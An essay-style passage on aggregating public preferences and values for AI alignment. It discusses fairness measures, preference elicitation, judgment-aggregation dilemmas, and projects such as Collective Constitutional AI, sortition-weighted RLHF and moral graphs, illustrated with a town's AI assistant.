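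Tomlin doubts that Broome's theory can explain who suffers the harm. If fairness is only a comparison of how far people's existing claims are satisfied, he argues, then people can't have a further claim to fair treatment, and treating them unfairly doesn't wrong them. In his example, a divorced father doesn't take his younger daughter on a trip to the zoo. The girl next door doesn't get to go either, but only the daughter seems to have grounds for complaint. To explain the difference, we need to know what the father owes to whom. The town faces the same question, because the assistant may serve its southern district worse than its northern one but still better than the next town serves anyone.

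Broome also holds that fairness concerns only how well claims are satisfied relative to one another. If the town cancelled the appointment and left both claimants in the cold, it would treat them perfectly fairly. Broome accepts that expediency can outweigh fairness, so he needn't recommend this, but any score built on his theory would need weights for fairness and expediency. The town could use his theory to identify unfairness and who suffers it, but not to decide how many repairs to give up to avoid it.

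### Three measures of fairness between groups

A town that decides to compare its districts must still choose what to compare. Suppose the assistant flags tenants who seem likely to fall behind on their rent. Of 100 tenants in the north, 50 will fall behind, and of 100 in the south, 20 will. In both districts the assistant flags 80% of those who will fall behind and 20% of those who won't, so it appears to treat the two districts equally.

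In the north it flags 40 tenants correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the south it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right only half the time. The town could make southern flags as reliable as northern ones by cutting the wrong ones from 16 to 4. But then a southern tenant who will pay on time would have a 5% chance of a wrong flag, compared with 20% for a northern one.

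Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this conflict is general, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time. If the share of people who will fall behind differs between two groups, no imperfect prediction can be equally reliable for both and also have the same rates of missed cases and false alarms in each. The right measure to equalise depends on what a flag leads to. If it brings an offer of help, the tenants who are missed lose the most, and the town has good reason to equalise the rate of missed cases. If landlords see the flags, tenants who are wrongly flagged may lose their homes.

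## Choosing for oneself and choosing rules for everyone

So far, the town has asked its residents only which of two answers they prefer. It could ask them which error rate to equalise and whether the two districts are the right groups to compare. According to the claim about data, the information about public values is missing because of the question the town asked, so a different question might recover it. Economists and philosophers have long known that one person can rank the same options differently depending on the question.

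### Tastes and values, consumers and citizens

Arrow made a distinction of this kind in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which presented his theorem. A person ranks states of society by his tastes when he considers only what he himself would consume in each, and by his values when he also applies his general standards of equity. A northern resident might enjoy getting every new streetlight first and still rank an even division higher. Arrow held that markets respond only to tastes and that a social ranking should start from values. The individual rankings in his theorem can therefore include people's views about fairness.

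Harsanyi made a similar distinction in the 1955 paper that contains his argument for adding up individual utilities. A person's subjective preferences may rest on his own interests or on anything else. He has ethical preferences only when he makes himself impartial, which he can do by imagining an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Suppose 60% of residents live in the north. A rule of repairing northern streets first is worth 6 to each northerner and 2 to each southerner, while equal treatment is worth 5 to everybody. A northerner who thinks only of himself prefers the first rule. If he imagines that he could be anyone, he expects 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 from it, so he prefers equal treatment. But if northerners gained 10 instead of 6, he would expect 6.8 from the first rule and would ethically prefer it.

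In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes testing this distinction by asking his students about a ski resort that Disney had planned in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or wanted to see it as it was, and many more would have gone to the resort. Yet nearly all of them thought the government was wrong to allow it. Sagoff concluded that people want things as consumers but make judgements as citizens about what their community should do. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask how much someone would pay for such a judgement.

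The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Preferences and Politics* (1991), explained why people who watch situation comedies may support public funding for serious broadcasting, without assuming that they are better people as citizens than as consumers. They may have aspirations for their society, but they may also want to limit their own future choices, or be willing to pay only if everyone else has to.

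### Rankings of whole arrangements

An economist can describe each of Sagoff's students with one consistent ranking. A student may rank an empty valley first, a resort where she skis second, and a resort she avoids third. She then says the resort should not exist, but buys a lift ticket if it does. Her purchase shows only that she prefers skiing at the resort to avoiding it.

This suggests a strong defence of aggregation. People can have preferences about whole social arrangements, including who gets what, who decides and who learns what about whom. Their rankings may therefore already include public values, and the town may have missed them because it offered the wrong options.

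The defence works even if everyone is selfish. Suppose each resident would gain 1 over a year from asking the assistant about the neighbours, and lose 3 from the neighbours asking about him. If the town shows him two answers to his own question and asks which serves him better, he picks the informative one, and so does everybody else. If the town asks which rule the assistant should follow, he compares 1 − 3 = −2 with 0 and chooses discretion, and again everybody agrees. The residents' interests are the same in both cases, but the second choice is between rules that apply to everyone, not answers to one person's question.

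When people do care about others, a sum of their preferences can count the same gain several times. Suppose the library can open late for one popular resident, who would gain 3, or early for two people who know nobody and would gain 2 each. Opening early has the higher total, 4 against 3. But if the popular resident has two friends who each value her gain at half what it is worth to her, opening late scores 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6, and the other two people lose because nobody else cares about their gains.

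A defender can avoid this by matching the rule for combining answers to the question asked. To add up benefits, the town should ask residents what each arrangement would do for them personally. To find out which arrangement people think is right, it can hold a vote in which each resident counts once, however many friends she has.

### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reports six surveys about self-driving cars that might have to choose between their passengers and a larger number of pedestrians. The surveys ran on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, between June and November 2015. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

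Participants still approved of the sacrifice when Bonnefon and colleagues asked them to imagine themselves in the car with a coworker, a relative or their own child. But they were less keen to buy a car that would make it, especially when they thought of family members inside. They wanted other people to buy cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in cars that protect the passenger.

So far this resembles the neighbours' secrets, where a rule for everyone would solve the problem. But participants also disapproved of regulations requiring the cars to minimise deaths. They rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median was 59 if the government imposed no rule and 21 if it imposed this one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the rule might therefore lead to more deaths, by delaying the adoption of cars that are safer overall.

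The same group thus supported a standard, declined to buy a product that met it and opposed a law that would enforce it. A defender of aggregation can reply that these answers are consistent, because someone may admire a sacrifice without thinking the state should demand it, or may distrust the people who would write the rule. That is plausible, but a developer who wants the public's view of how a car should behave still has to choose among three answers.

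The surveys were also hypothetical, and few participants had probably ridden in a self-driving car in 2015. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys because they may not reflect reality. The figures of 59 and 21 are better evidence that the wording of the question matters than of how many cars would sell.

### Paying to stay and paying for everyone to leave

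In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks of TikTok and Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a sum of money at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

The researchers first asked what users would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, and about 90% of users put a positive value on access. When the researchers said they would ask the other participating students at the university to leave too, the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, they asked about a plan in which all the participating students would leave together. Users now said they would pay an average of $24 for this on TikTok and $6 on Instagram.

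If we take these averages at face value, we can work out a comparison that the students never stated directly. Suppose a world in which nobody on campus uses the platform is worth 0 to a user. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −24, and being the only one to leave is worth 55 less than that, or −79.

| Four weeks in which | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
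| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

A user who stays is therefore making the best of a bad situation. Her price for leaving alone measures the difference between the second and third rows of the table, just as each of the two sisters who sold their data priced her own decision and not the joint result. Adding up the first set of prices for 100 TikTok users suggests that closing the platform for a month would cost them $5,500, but by their answers to the last question, they would gain $2,400.

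Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Non-users wanted the platforms gone even more than users did, and 83% of TikTok's non-users were willing to pay something for a shared month without it. Among users who wished everyone would leave, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% of participants wanted to live in a world without it.

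Even here the collective question had more than one version. About 60% of TikTok's users put a negative value on its presence on campus for the four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram's users, 46% put a negative value on its presence and 57% preferred a world without it. These answers needn't conflict, because a month's break on one campus is different from a world where nobody ever invented the platform. The two measures were also highly correlated across participants. But a regulator asking whether most TikTok users would rather be rid of it would get opposite answers from the two questions. The participants were all college students, and Bursztyn and colleagues expect the amounts to differ in other groups.

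The result helps the defender of aggregation more than the critic. The last question asks individuals for preferences, and the researchers average the answers. They found the trap by using the ordinary method on a better set of options. (The students may still have ranked those options by taste alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether they had views about what is right.)

### Whose goals the system serves

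Students who stay on TikTok make things worse for those who leave, and an AI system can similarly affect people other than its operator. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two ideas that much writing on AI alignment treats as one. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

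In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't care and carries on, he has the system he wanted and the failure is social. The system behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody could tell from the recommendations alone which kind of failure it was.

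The town's ratings mostly concern the person asking and leave out most effects on other people, such as the family next door. Korinek and Balwit think the system should weigh these effects but need not eliminate them, since an assistant that never affected a third party could hardly do anything.

One way to include everyone is to give the system a social welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome for society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit point out that the usual formulas are based only on consequences and can miss other things a society values. Another way is to put a perfect altruist in charge, but he becomes a dictator if he misjudges what people want or if they change their minds.

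Their more modest practical proposal is that an AI system should respect the parts of a ranking that society agrees on, and that politics should settle the rest where it needs settling. For example, society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B and C compare. Such agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. Nearly everyone thinks saving lives is good, and that counts as agreement despite a few dissenters.

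Relaxing unanimity can bring back cycles. Suppose A counts as better than B whenever at least 90% of people prefer it, and ten equal groups rank ten options. The first group ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and so on. Nine groups out of ten then prefer option 1 to option 2, nine out of ten prefer 2 to 3, and so on until nine out of ten prefer 10 to 1, which completes a cycle. Real opinions rarely follow such a neat pattern, and with only a few options a 90% threshold can't produce a cycle. But a language model can choose among a vast number of answers, so the town would do better to look for agreement on a short list of rules.

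### What the raters' choices contain

A comparison between two answers doesn't record whether the rater was choosing as a consumer or as a citizen. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* lists this among the method's limits, along with its failure to record raters' reasons or how strong their preferences are. The distinction can disappear even when developers tell raters what to consider. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI reduced their feedback to a single reward.

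The loss can reverse the result. Suppose that 90% of people who think about what the curious neighbour wants prefer the informative answer, and 90% of people who think about how a town office should behave prefer the discreet one. If 30% of the raters think about the town office and the rest think about the neighbour, the informative answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons. If 70% think about the office, it wins 34%. The fitted reward is higher for the informative answer by about 0.66 in the first case and higher for the discreet answer by the same amount in the second, although nobody's opinion about neighbours or offices has changed.

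In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited preference data to identify the values it contains. They drew up a list of values from philosophy and ethics journals, and five researchers applied it by hand to 6,501 entries from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published.

| Value | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
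| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The annotators labelled a trial set of 200 entries consistently, with an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to that dataset and two others, where information and knowledge again dominated. They conclude that prosocial and democratic values are the least represented.

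That is true of the conversations' topics, but it doesn't show what the raters rewarded. The audit covered both the answers that raters chose and those they rejected. A value that appears equally often in both has no effect on the reward, however common it is. A rare value may also matter a great deal. About 200 of the 6,501 entries concerned justice or rights, and if raters consistently chose the just answer in such cases, the reward function could learn to favour it there. People ask an assistant about recipes and spelling more often than about justice, so a low share is partly to be expected.

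In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Rajiv Movva and colleagues looked for features of an answer that predict whether people prefer it. They found that preferences depend heavily on where the data come from. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informality, which annotators in the Anthropic dataset marked down. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, tended to vote against answers that refused a request, often in favour of toxic ones. These voters were probably judging answers to their own requests, and their votes don't show that they would choose a toxic assistant as the rule for everyone.

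*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses answers to a question about rules. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries described how an AI system should always behave, whatever its task. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers and equality or social justice in 12%. Only 2% asked for privacy. One person asked for autonomy, three asked for the opposite, and nobody mentioned democracy.

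The count for autonomy is misleading, because the coders had a separate category for AI systems that try to influence people. About 18% of respondents objected to such influence, and many of them wanted the system to leave the decision to the human, which the town would call respect for autonomy. The autonomy count therefore depends on how the coders divided up the answers, and two human coders reached only moderate agreement.

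The figure for privacy is harder to explain away. More than 80% of Americans in Bozeman's survey backed privacy when he asked about it by name. The two surveys asked different people about different subjects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the form of the question must account for some of the gap. The PRISM answers averaged 40 words, and the survey had about 20 questions and typically took 13 minutes. People wrote what came to mind, and a standard they take for granted may not come to mind until someone breaks it. Asking about rules is therefore not enough if people have to think of all the rules themselves.

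Developers may also stop asking people. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the review of 94 alignment papers, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues note a shift towards synthetic data and using language models to judge other models. They worry that this shift will close off other ways of contesting which values a system should have. A model that imitates raters could reproduce their mixture of standpoints, and the town could no longer ask the raters what they meant.

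### One value at a time

A more direct repair is to name the value in the question. Instead of asking which answer is better, the town could ask which one keeps confidences better and, separately, which one is more useful. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, turn this into a method. They fit a separate score to the comparisons for each value, using the Bradley–Terry model. They then look for weights that explain people's overall choices, so that a person's score for an answer y might be

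0.3 × confidentiality(y) + 0.7 × usefulness(y)

The scores for what each value means are the same for everyone, but the weights can differ between groups. The method groups people so that each group represents its members well and differs clearly from the others.

The test used data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The values were time, cost and comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues labelled the routes for comfort from the timetable, without asking the travellers. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains.

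The method matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices with one set of weights for everybody, and 84.5% with three groups. Roughly 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. Although the method had no information about why anyone was travelling, the groups fit people's reasons sensibly, with business travellers unusually common in the time group and shoppers in the cost group.

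An ordinary reward function with no named values matched 96.4%. Part of its lead may come from a flexible network memorising choices, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values. In the result for a single group, comfort received nearly all the weight. In 28% of cases one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter interval, so there was no label to constrain the model's comfort score. The researchers suspect that the model fitted people's choices by adjusting these unconstrained scores. A score named after a value may therefore partly measure something else.

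The 2026 extension, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, deals with sequences of actions, such as driving to a destination while respecting pedestrians. It tests the method on 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated drivers. On comparisons the method had not seen, its learned safety score agreed with the drivers' own comparisons 88% of the time, and its comfort score 75% of the time. But the simulated people weighed options by a weighted sum of values and agreed about what those values meant, so the test shows that the method can recover such a structure without showing that real people have one.

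The assumption that people agree on what a value means is a strong one. When the PRISM respondents explained what they meant by truthfulness, some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted all sides, and a few wanted unpopular views that others suppress. If the town asked which of two answers was more truthful, these people could give opposite labels. No shared score would fit those labels well, so the method would at least reveal the disagreement, which a single overall comparison would hide.

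The approach would help the town a lot with confidentiality. Most residents could probably agree on which answer reveals less, even if they disagreed about how much that matters. But the weights come from raters' overall choices, so a rater who enjoys gossip still lowers the weight on confidentiality. To treat confidentiality as a standard, the town would have to set its weight by a separate decision or make it a limit that usefulness can't outweigh.

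Naming equity wouldn't help a rater who sees only one exchange, so the town would also need to show her both districts' records.

### What better questions can and cannot supply

Much of the claim about data is a criticism of current practice, which the town could change without giving up aggregation. It could include the family next door, show residents whole records, offer them rules instead of replies, and tell them whether to answer for themselves or for the town. People can have preferences about public values, and the TikTok experiment suggests that asking about those preferences can change the result completely.

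The answers still don't determine which question the town should have asked. People in the car surveys gave one answer about morality, another about buying and a third about law. The town could ask residents which of these should count, but it would have to word that question too, and decide how to combine the answers. At some point somebody has to adopt a procedure that no earlier preferences selected. This is as true of elections as of RLHF, so it is no reason to prefer an official's guess to a survey. But it does mean that a developer can't defend a reward function just by saying that the preferences came from the public.

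Residents may also have no settled view. People who support privacy in general may never have considered whether the benefits office should tell a landlord about a pending claim. If asked to compare options, they will still give an answer, and the record will look the same however long they thought about it.

Even a ranking of rules doesn't show why people hold it. Suppose 60% of a town's residents vote to repair the northern streets first. They may do so because they live there, or because they think the north has the better claim, since the hospital is there. In the first case, the town has learned what a majority wants for itself. In the second, the voters are proposing a standard that southerners could accept or dispute, and that would favour the south if the hospital moved there. The votes are the same in both cases, so the town has to ask people for their reasons to tell which it is.

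## Gathering principles and reasons instead of preferences

If the town asks residents for their reasons as well as their votes, it also has to combine the reasons. Majority votes on the reasons can contradict the majority vote on the conclusion, even if no resident has made a mistake.

Suppose the town may share residents' records only if the use serves the public and the people affected have consented. A hospital asks which homes lack heating, and a committee of three votes on the request.

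| | Does the use serve the public? | Did those affected consent? | May the town share the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members apply the rule correctly. But if they reported the three majorities in a letter, they would be telling the hospital that it meets both conditions and still can't have the records. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges. Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that needs a common view on connected questions.

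RLHF can produce the same contradiction. Suppose residents split three ways like the committee and rate answers to the three questions separately. "Yes" then gets the higher reward on both conditions, and "no" gets it on the conclusion. An assistant strongly optimized for those rewards would give these three answers, a combination that no resident believes.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assume that each member accepts either a statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements he or she accepts. If the questions include two separate statements and their conjunction, no procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will be equally rational while meeting three conditions:

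- The procedure works for every combination of rational judgments that members might hold.
- It counts every member equally.
- It treats every statement alike, so that the group's view of a statement depends only on which members accept it, and the same pattern of support always has the same result.

The committee's votes contain the core of a proof. If the procedure counts members equally and treats statements alike, whether it accepts a statement depends only on how many members do. "The use serves the public", "those affected consented" and "the town may not share the records" each have two supporters, so the committee must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them is also a contradiction, because the committee would hold that the use doesn't serve the public and that the town may share the records anyway.

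A committee of five has the same problem if two members accept both conditions, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second and one accepts neither. Three members then accept each condition, but three also deny that both hold. Similar splits are possible for every larger odd number of members. With an even number, half can accept a statement and half its negation. If the procedure treats the two alike, it must either accept both and contradict itself or accept neither and leave the question open.

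Giving up equal weight for members doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. If the questions are connected closely enough, a procedure that decides each statement separately, always reaches rational judgments and respects unanimous ones must copy one member's judgments. The version of Arrow's theorem for people who are never indifferent between two options follows from this result.

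### When a group overrules its members

A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, but to keep its views consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority. List and Pettit point out that many groups have to justify what they do to their members or to outsiders. If the benefits office accepted that both conditions were met but still turned the hospital down, it could not explain the decision, and the next applicant would not know what to prove.

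The problem also builds up over time. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts, though different majorities supported the two earlier promises. The party must then take back a promise or adopt a policy that most of its members reject. They argue that a group which wants to be held to its word will sometimes need a view that doesn't follow from its members' views on that question.

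In another example, the three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the group votes on each condition first and draws its conclusion from the results, it will buy the guard even though every member is against it.

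This seems like the wrong result for the workers, because the money is their own and nobody else has asked for an explanation. But the benefits office owes the hospital and the residents a decision that follows from the town's rule, so it has better reason to let the votes on the conditions decide. Whether a group should reason as a group therefore depends on its purpose and who it answers to.

These cases support a modest kind of group agency, in which a group holds a view that few or none of its members hold. They show that we can't determine the group's view of each question from the members' views of that question alone. They don't show that the group has a mind of its own or that anything is valuable apart from individuals, since the company's decision still depends entirely on how three workers voted.

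### Ways out of the dilemma

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that this problem does not arise if members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Anna, Bill and Carla can't form such a line. Anna shares one view with Bill and another with Carla, so she would have to stand between them, but she can't because she alone thinks the town may share the records.

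A group can also decline to answer. If it accepts a statement only when more than two-thirds of its members do, it will never accept both conditions along with the refusal. If it did, fewer than a third of its members would reject each statement, so at least one member would have to accept all three, which no rational person does. But the threshold rises with the number of conditions. A rule with ten conditions needs more than ten-elevenths, or about 91%, and a group that requires so much agreement will leave many questions open. Our committee would reach no view on any of the three statements, because each has exactly two-thirds support.

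Most practical solutions stop treating the questions separately. The committee could vote on the two conditions and infer the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and say nothing about the conditions. More generally, it could take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers constrain later ones. Whoever sets that order then decides which member's position the committee adopts. If it votes first on the two conditions, it shares the records, as Anna wants. If it votes on sharing and then on whether the use serves the public, it must conclude that people did not consent, as Bill believes. If it votes on sharing and then on consent, it must deny that the use serves the public, as Carla does.

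Computer scientists who merge conflicting databases have a neater method, which chooses the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the members' answers. Anna's answers differ from Bill's on two questions and from Carla's on two, for a total of four disagreements. Bill's and Carla's answers also total four each, so the method produces a three-way tie. It does rule out rejecting both conditions, which would give five disagreements.

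### A constitution written by the public

The best-known attempt to gather principles from the public is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project carried out in 2023. It builds on a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses the list to compare possible answers, in place of human raters. In the collective version, about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, proposed principles and voted on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, so a typical participant voted on only about 3% of the statements. The resulting constitution had 75 clauses.

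The voting platform Polis looks for statements with support in different camps. Suppose 800 participants belong to one camp and 200 to another. If 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 74% support overall. A statement supported by 65% of each camp has only 65% overall, but it scores higher if we multiply the two camps' shares, as Nash welfare does with utilities. Multiplying the shares gives a minority some protection against a principle it dislikes, though somebody has to decide how to sort people into camps.

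The researchers reported in 2024 that a model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the developers' constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The comparison doesn't show whether the model followed the 75 clauses when they conflicted.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that many of the statements were too vague to guide anyone. For example, participants agreed that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. They also wanted it to remain unbiased and state only proven facts, and to work actively against historical injustices. A constitution with these clauses has no rule for which should prevail when a resident asks why the southern district waits longer for repairs. The language model applying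 it has to settle such conflicts without any vote on how it should.

### A panel drawn by lot

Researchers have since used the 75 clauses to evaluate other methods. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used them to test whether the choice of raters matters. They started with the preferences in the PRISM dataset and borrowed a method that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to pick members by lot. The method allows only panels that meet quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. It then uses the lottery that gives the person least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance of selection.

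Sana and colleagues trained one model on a single panel of 145 raters and another on all 1,394 raters, weighted by their chances of selection. They compared both with a model trained on all raters weighted equally. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses and judged which answers best fitted the clause. It preferred the panel model's answers to the equally weighted model's 61.8% of the time, though the panel supplied only a tenth as many comparisons.

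The weighted model beat the one trained on everyone only 52% of the time, which makes the panel's success harder to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting raters by their chances of selection has the same objective as training on a single panel, when that objective is averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If better representation explained the whole improvement, the two methods should do about equally well. Some of the panel's lead may come from the particular people in it, or from training on each of its comparisons about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues partly tested the second explanation by stopping the panel's training earlier, which did not change the ranking of the models. They did not report how other panels would have performed.

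The quotas matched the population of the United States, yet only 56 of the 145 panel members were located there. A panel matched on age and religion may not share the population's views on what a public office should do, and Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, drops "democratic" from the title. Like other raters, the panel members gave their input by comparing answers. The experiment suggests that changing the raters can bring a model somewhat closer to principles that the public endorses, without asking the raters about principles.

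### A machine that drafts common ground

Deliberation gives people a chance to change their minds before anyone counts votes. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to help with this by drafting statements for a group. It grew out of 2022 work in which researchers trained a language model to write statements that a diverse group was likely to approve.

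Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, the system drafts and ranks new versions, and the members choose between them.

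In experiments reported in 2024 with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The lead is modest, but a machine can serve many more groups than a trained mediator can. Several of the researchers have since studied language models that stand in for absent participants. Halpern and colleagues distinguish this work, which uses AI to help people decide together, from work that uses social choice theory to train AI, and they expect each to benefit the other.

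The written criticisms would be more useful than a vote count to a town that wanted a rule about confidences. A resident could explain that people won't apply for rent relief if neighbours can find out, and someone who had never thought about this might change her mind. But the system selects statements by predicted approval, and vague statements are easier to approve. "The assistant should respect privacy while remaining helpful" might win easily and change nothing for the family next door.

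### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to avoid vague statements by asking about choices. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts from a specific question someone might ask an AI system, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot asks each participant what is important in answering it and what choices they have made in real life. It then writes a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when choosing well. Klingefjord and colleagues took this idea of a value partly from Charles Taylor, who described values as the language we use to judge some choices as higher or nobler than others.

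One participant's card about the girl's question was about whether the system could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda, and another's was about whether it could help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Cards like these give a language model much more guidance than the word "freedom" or "tradition" alone. They can also reveal disagreements between people who use the same word. "Honesty", for instance, might mean qualifying a claim to fit the evidence, noticing how the other person could misunderstand it, or speaking from the heart even when that is risky. Respondents to PRISM who all asked for truthfulness would probably have produced several different cards.

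Participants next look at pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. A value is wiser if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it balances the other's concern with something else. The answers form a network called the moral graph, in which each link points from one card to a wiser one in a given context.

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averages and ordinary votes on values because people live in different circumstances and learn over time. An average would give a city dweller and a villager the same guidance and would hold back anyone who had learned something that most people hadn't. In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest. These people included women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had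 labelled them as experts. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

This shows that people with opposed politics can find such a procedure fair, but the values at the top may not be wiser, since a group can be satisfied and still be mistaken. The graph's links also come from individual judgments, so majorities can form a Condorcet cycle here too. Klingefjord and colleagues left the last step, training a model on the graph, to future work.

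The method has a more specific weakness for public values. If a participant offers a political slogan, the chatbot asks about a personal choice instead. Klingefjord and colleagues count a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and they regard getting past such statements as an advantage. That probably makes a discussion of abortion less heated. But a resident who says that the town must treat both districts alike is also defending a political arrangement. If the interviewer turns her statement into a card about treating her own children fairly, the card will record something sincere but omit the standard she wanted the town to meet.

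### Jurors from three centuries

A jury of reward functions can make disagreement visible, and developers can keep the jury up to date by replacing some of its members. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a three-stage system. Developers first fit a small number of shared reward functions and represent each rater's personal reward function as a weighted sum of them. A jury of these personal reward functions then ranks the possible answers to a question, and a voting rule picks one. Later, as opinions change, the developers recruit new raters and estimate only their weights, which takes far less data than starting again.

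The abstract of an earlier version of *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* reports a test that used both PRISM and simulated people from the past. The current version uses only simulated people, from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each simulated person has weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the weights by hand, giving more to authority and purity in earlier centuries and more to equality in later ones. Juries of 30 voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules.

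When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules produced the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came equally from all three centuries, the rules produced the same answer to only one question. On gender equality, the rules that rely on first choices (plurality and instant-runoff voting) usually gave the sixteenth-century jury's answer, while the Borda and Copeland rules usually gave the twentieth-century jury's. No rule gave the modern jury's favourite. A developer who chose plurality voting because it is familiar would have given the mixed jury the sixteenth-century answer on this topic, even though only a third of its jurors came from that century.

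Freedman made up the jurors, so the experiment can't show how often real juries would split this way. It does show how much the voting rule can affect the answer when people disagree deeply. The votes are also explicit, so an auditor can find out which jurors and which rule produced an answer, whereas RLHF with one pooled reward function provides no such record.

Freedman also proves a bound on how far a jury can lag behind changing opinions. If the population's values move by at most δ each year, and the jury contains equal numbers recruited in each of the last ω years, staleness adds at most

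(ω − 1) × δ / 2

to the difference between the jury's values and the population's. A jury recruited over five years is out of date by at most 2δ on average. A shorter period keeps it fresher but leaves fewer jurors, so their views represent the population less reliably. The theorem treats every change as something to follow. It doesn't distinguish a town that has learned something about privacy from one that has become used to having none.

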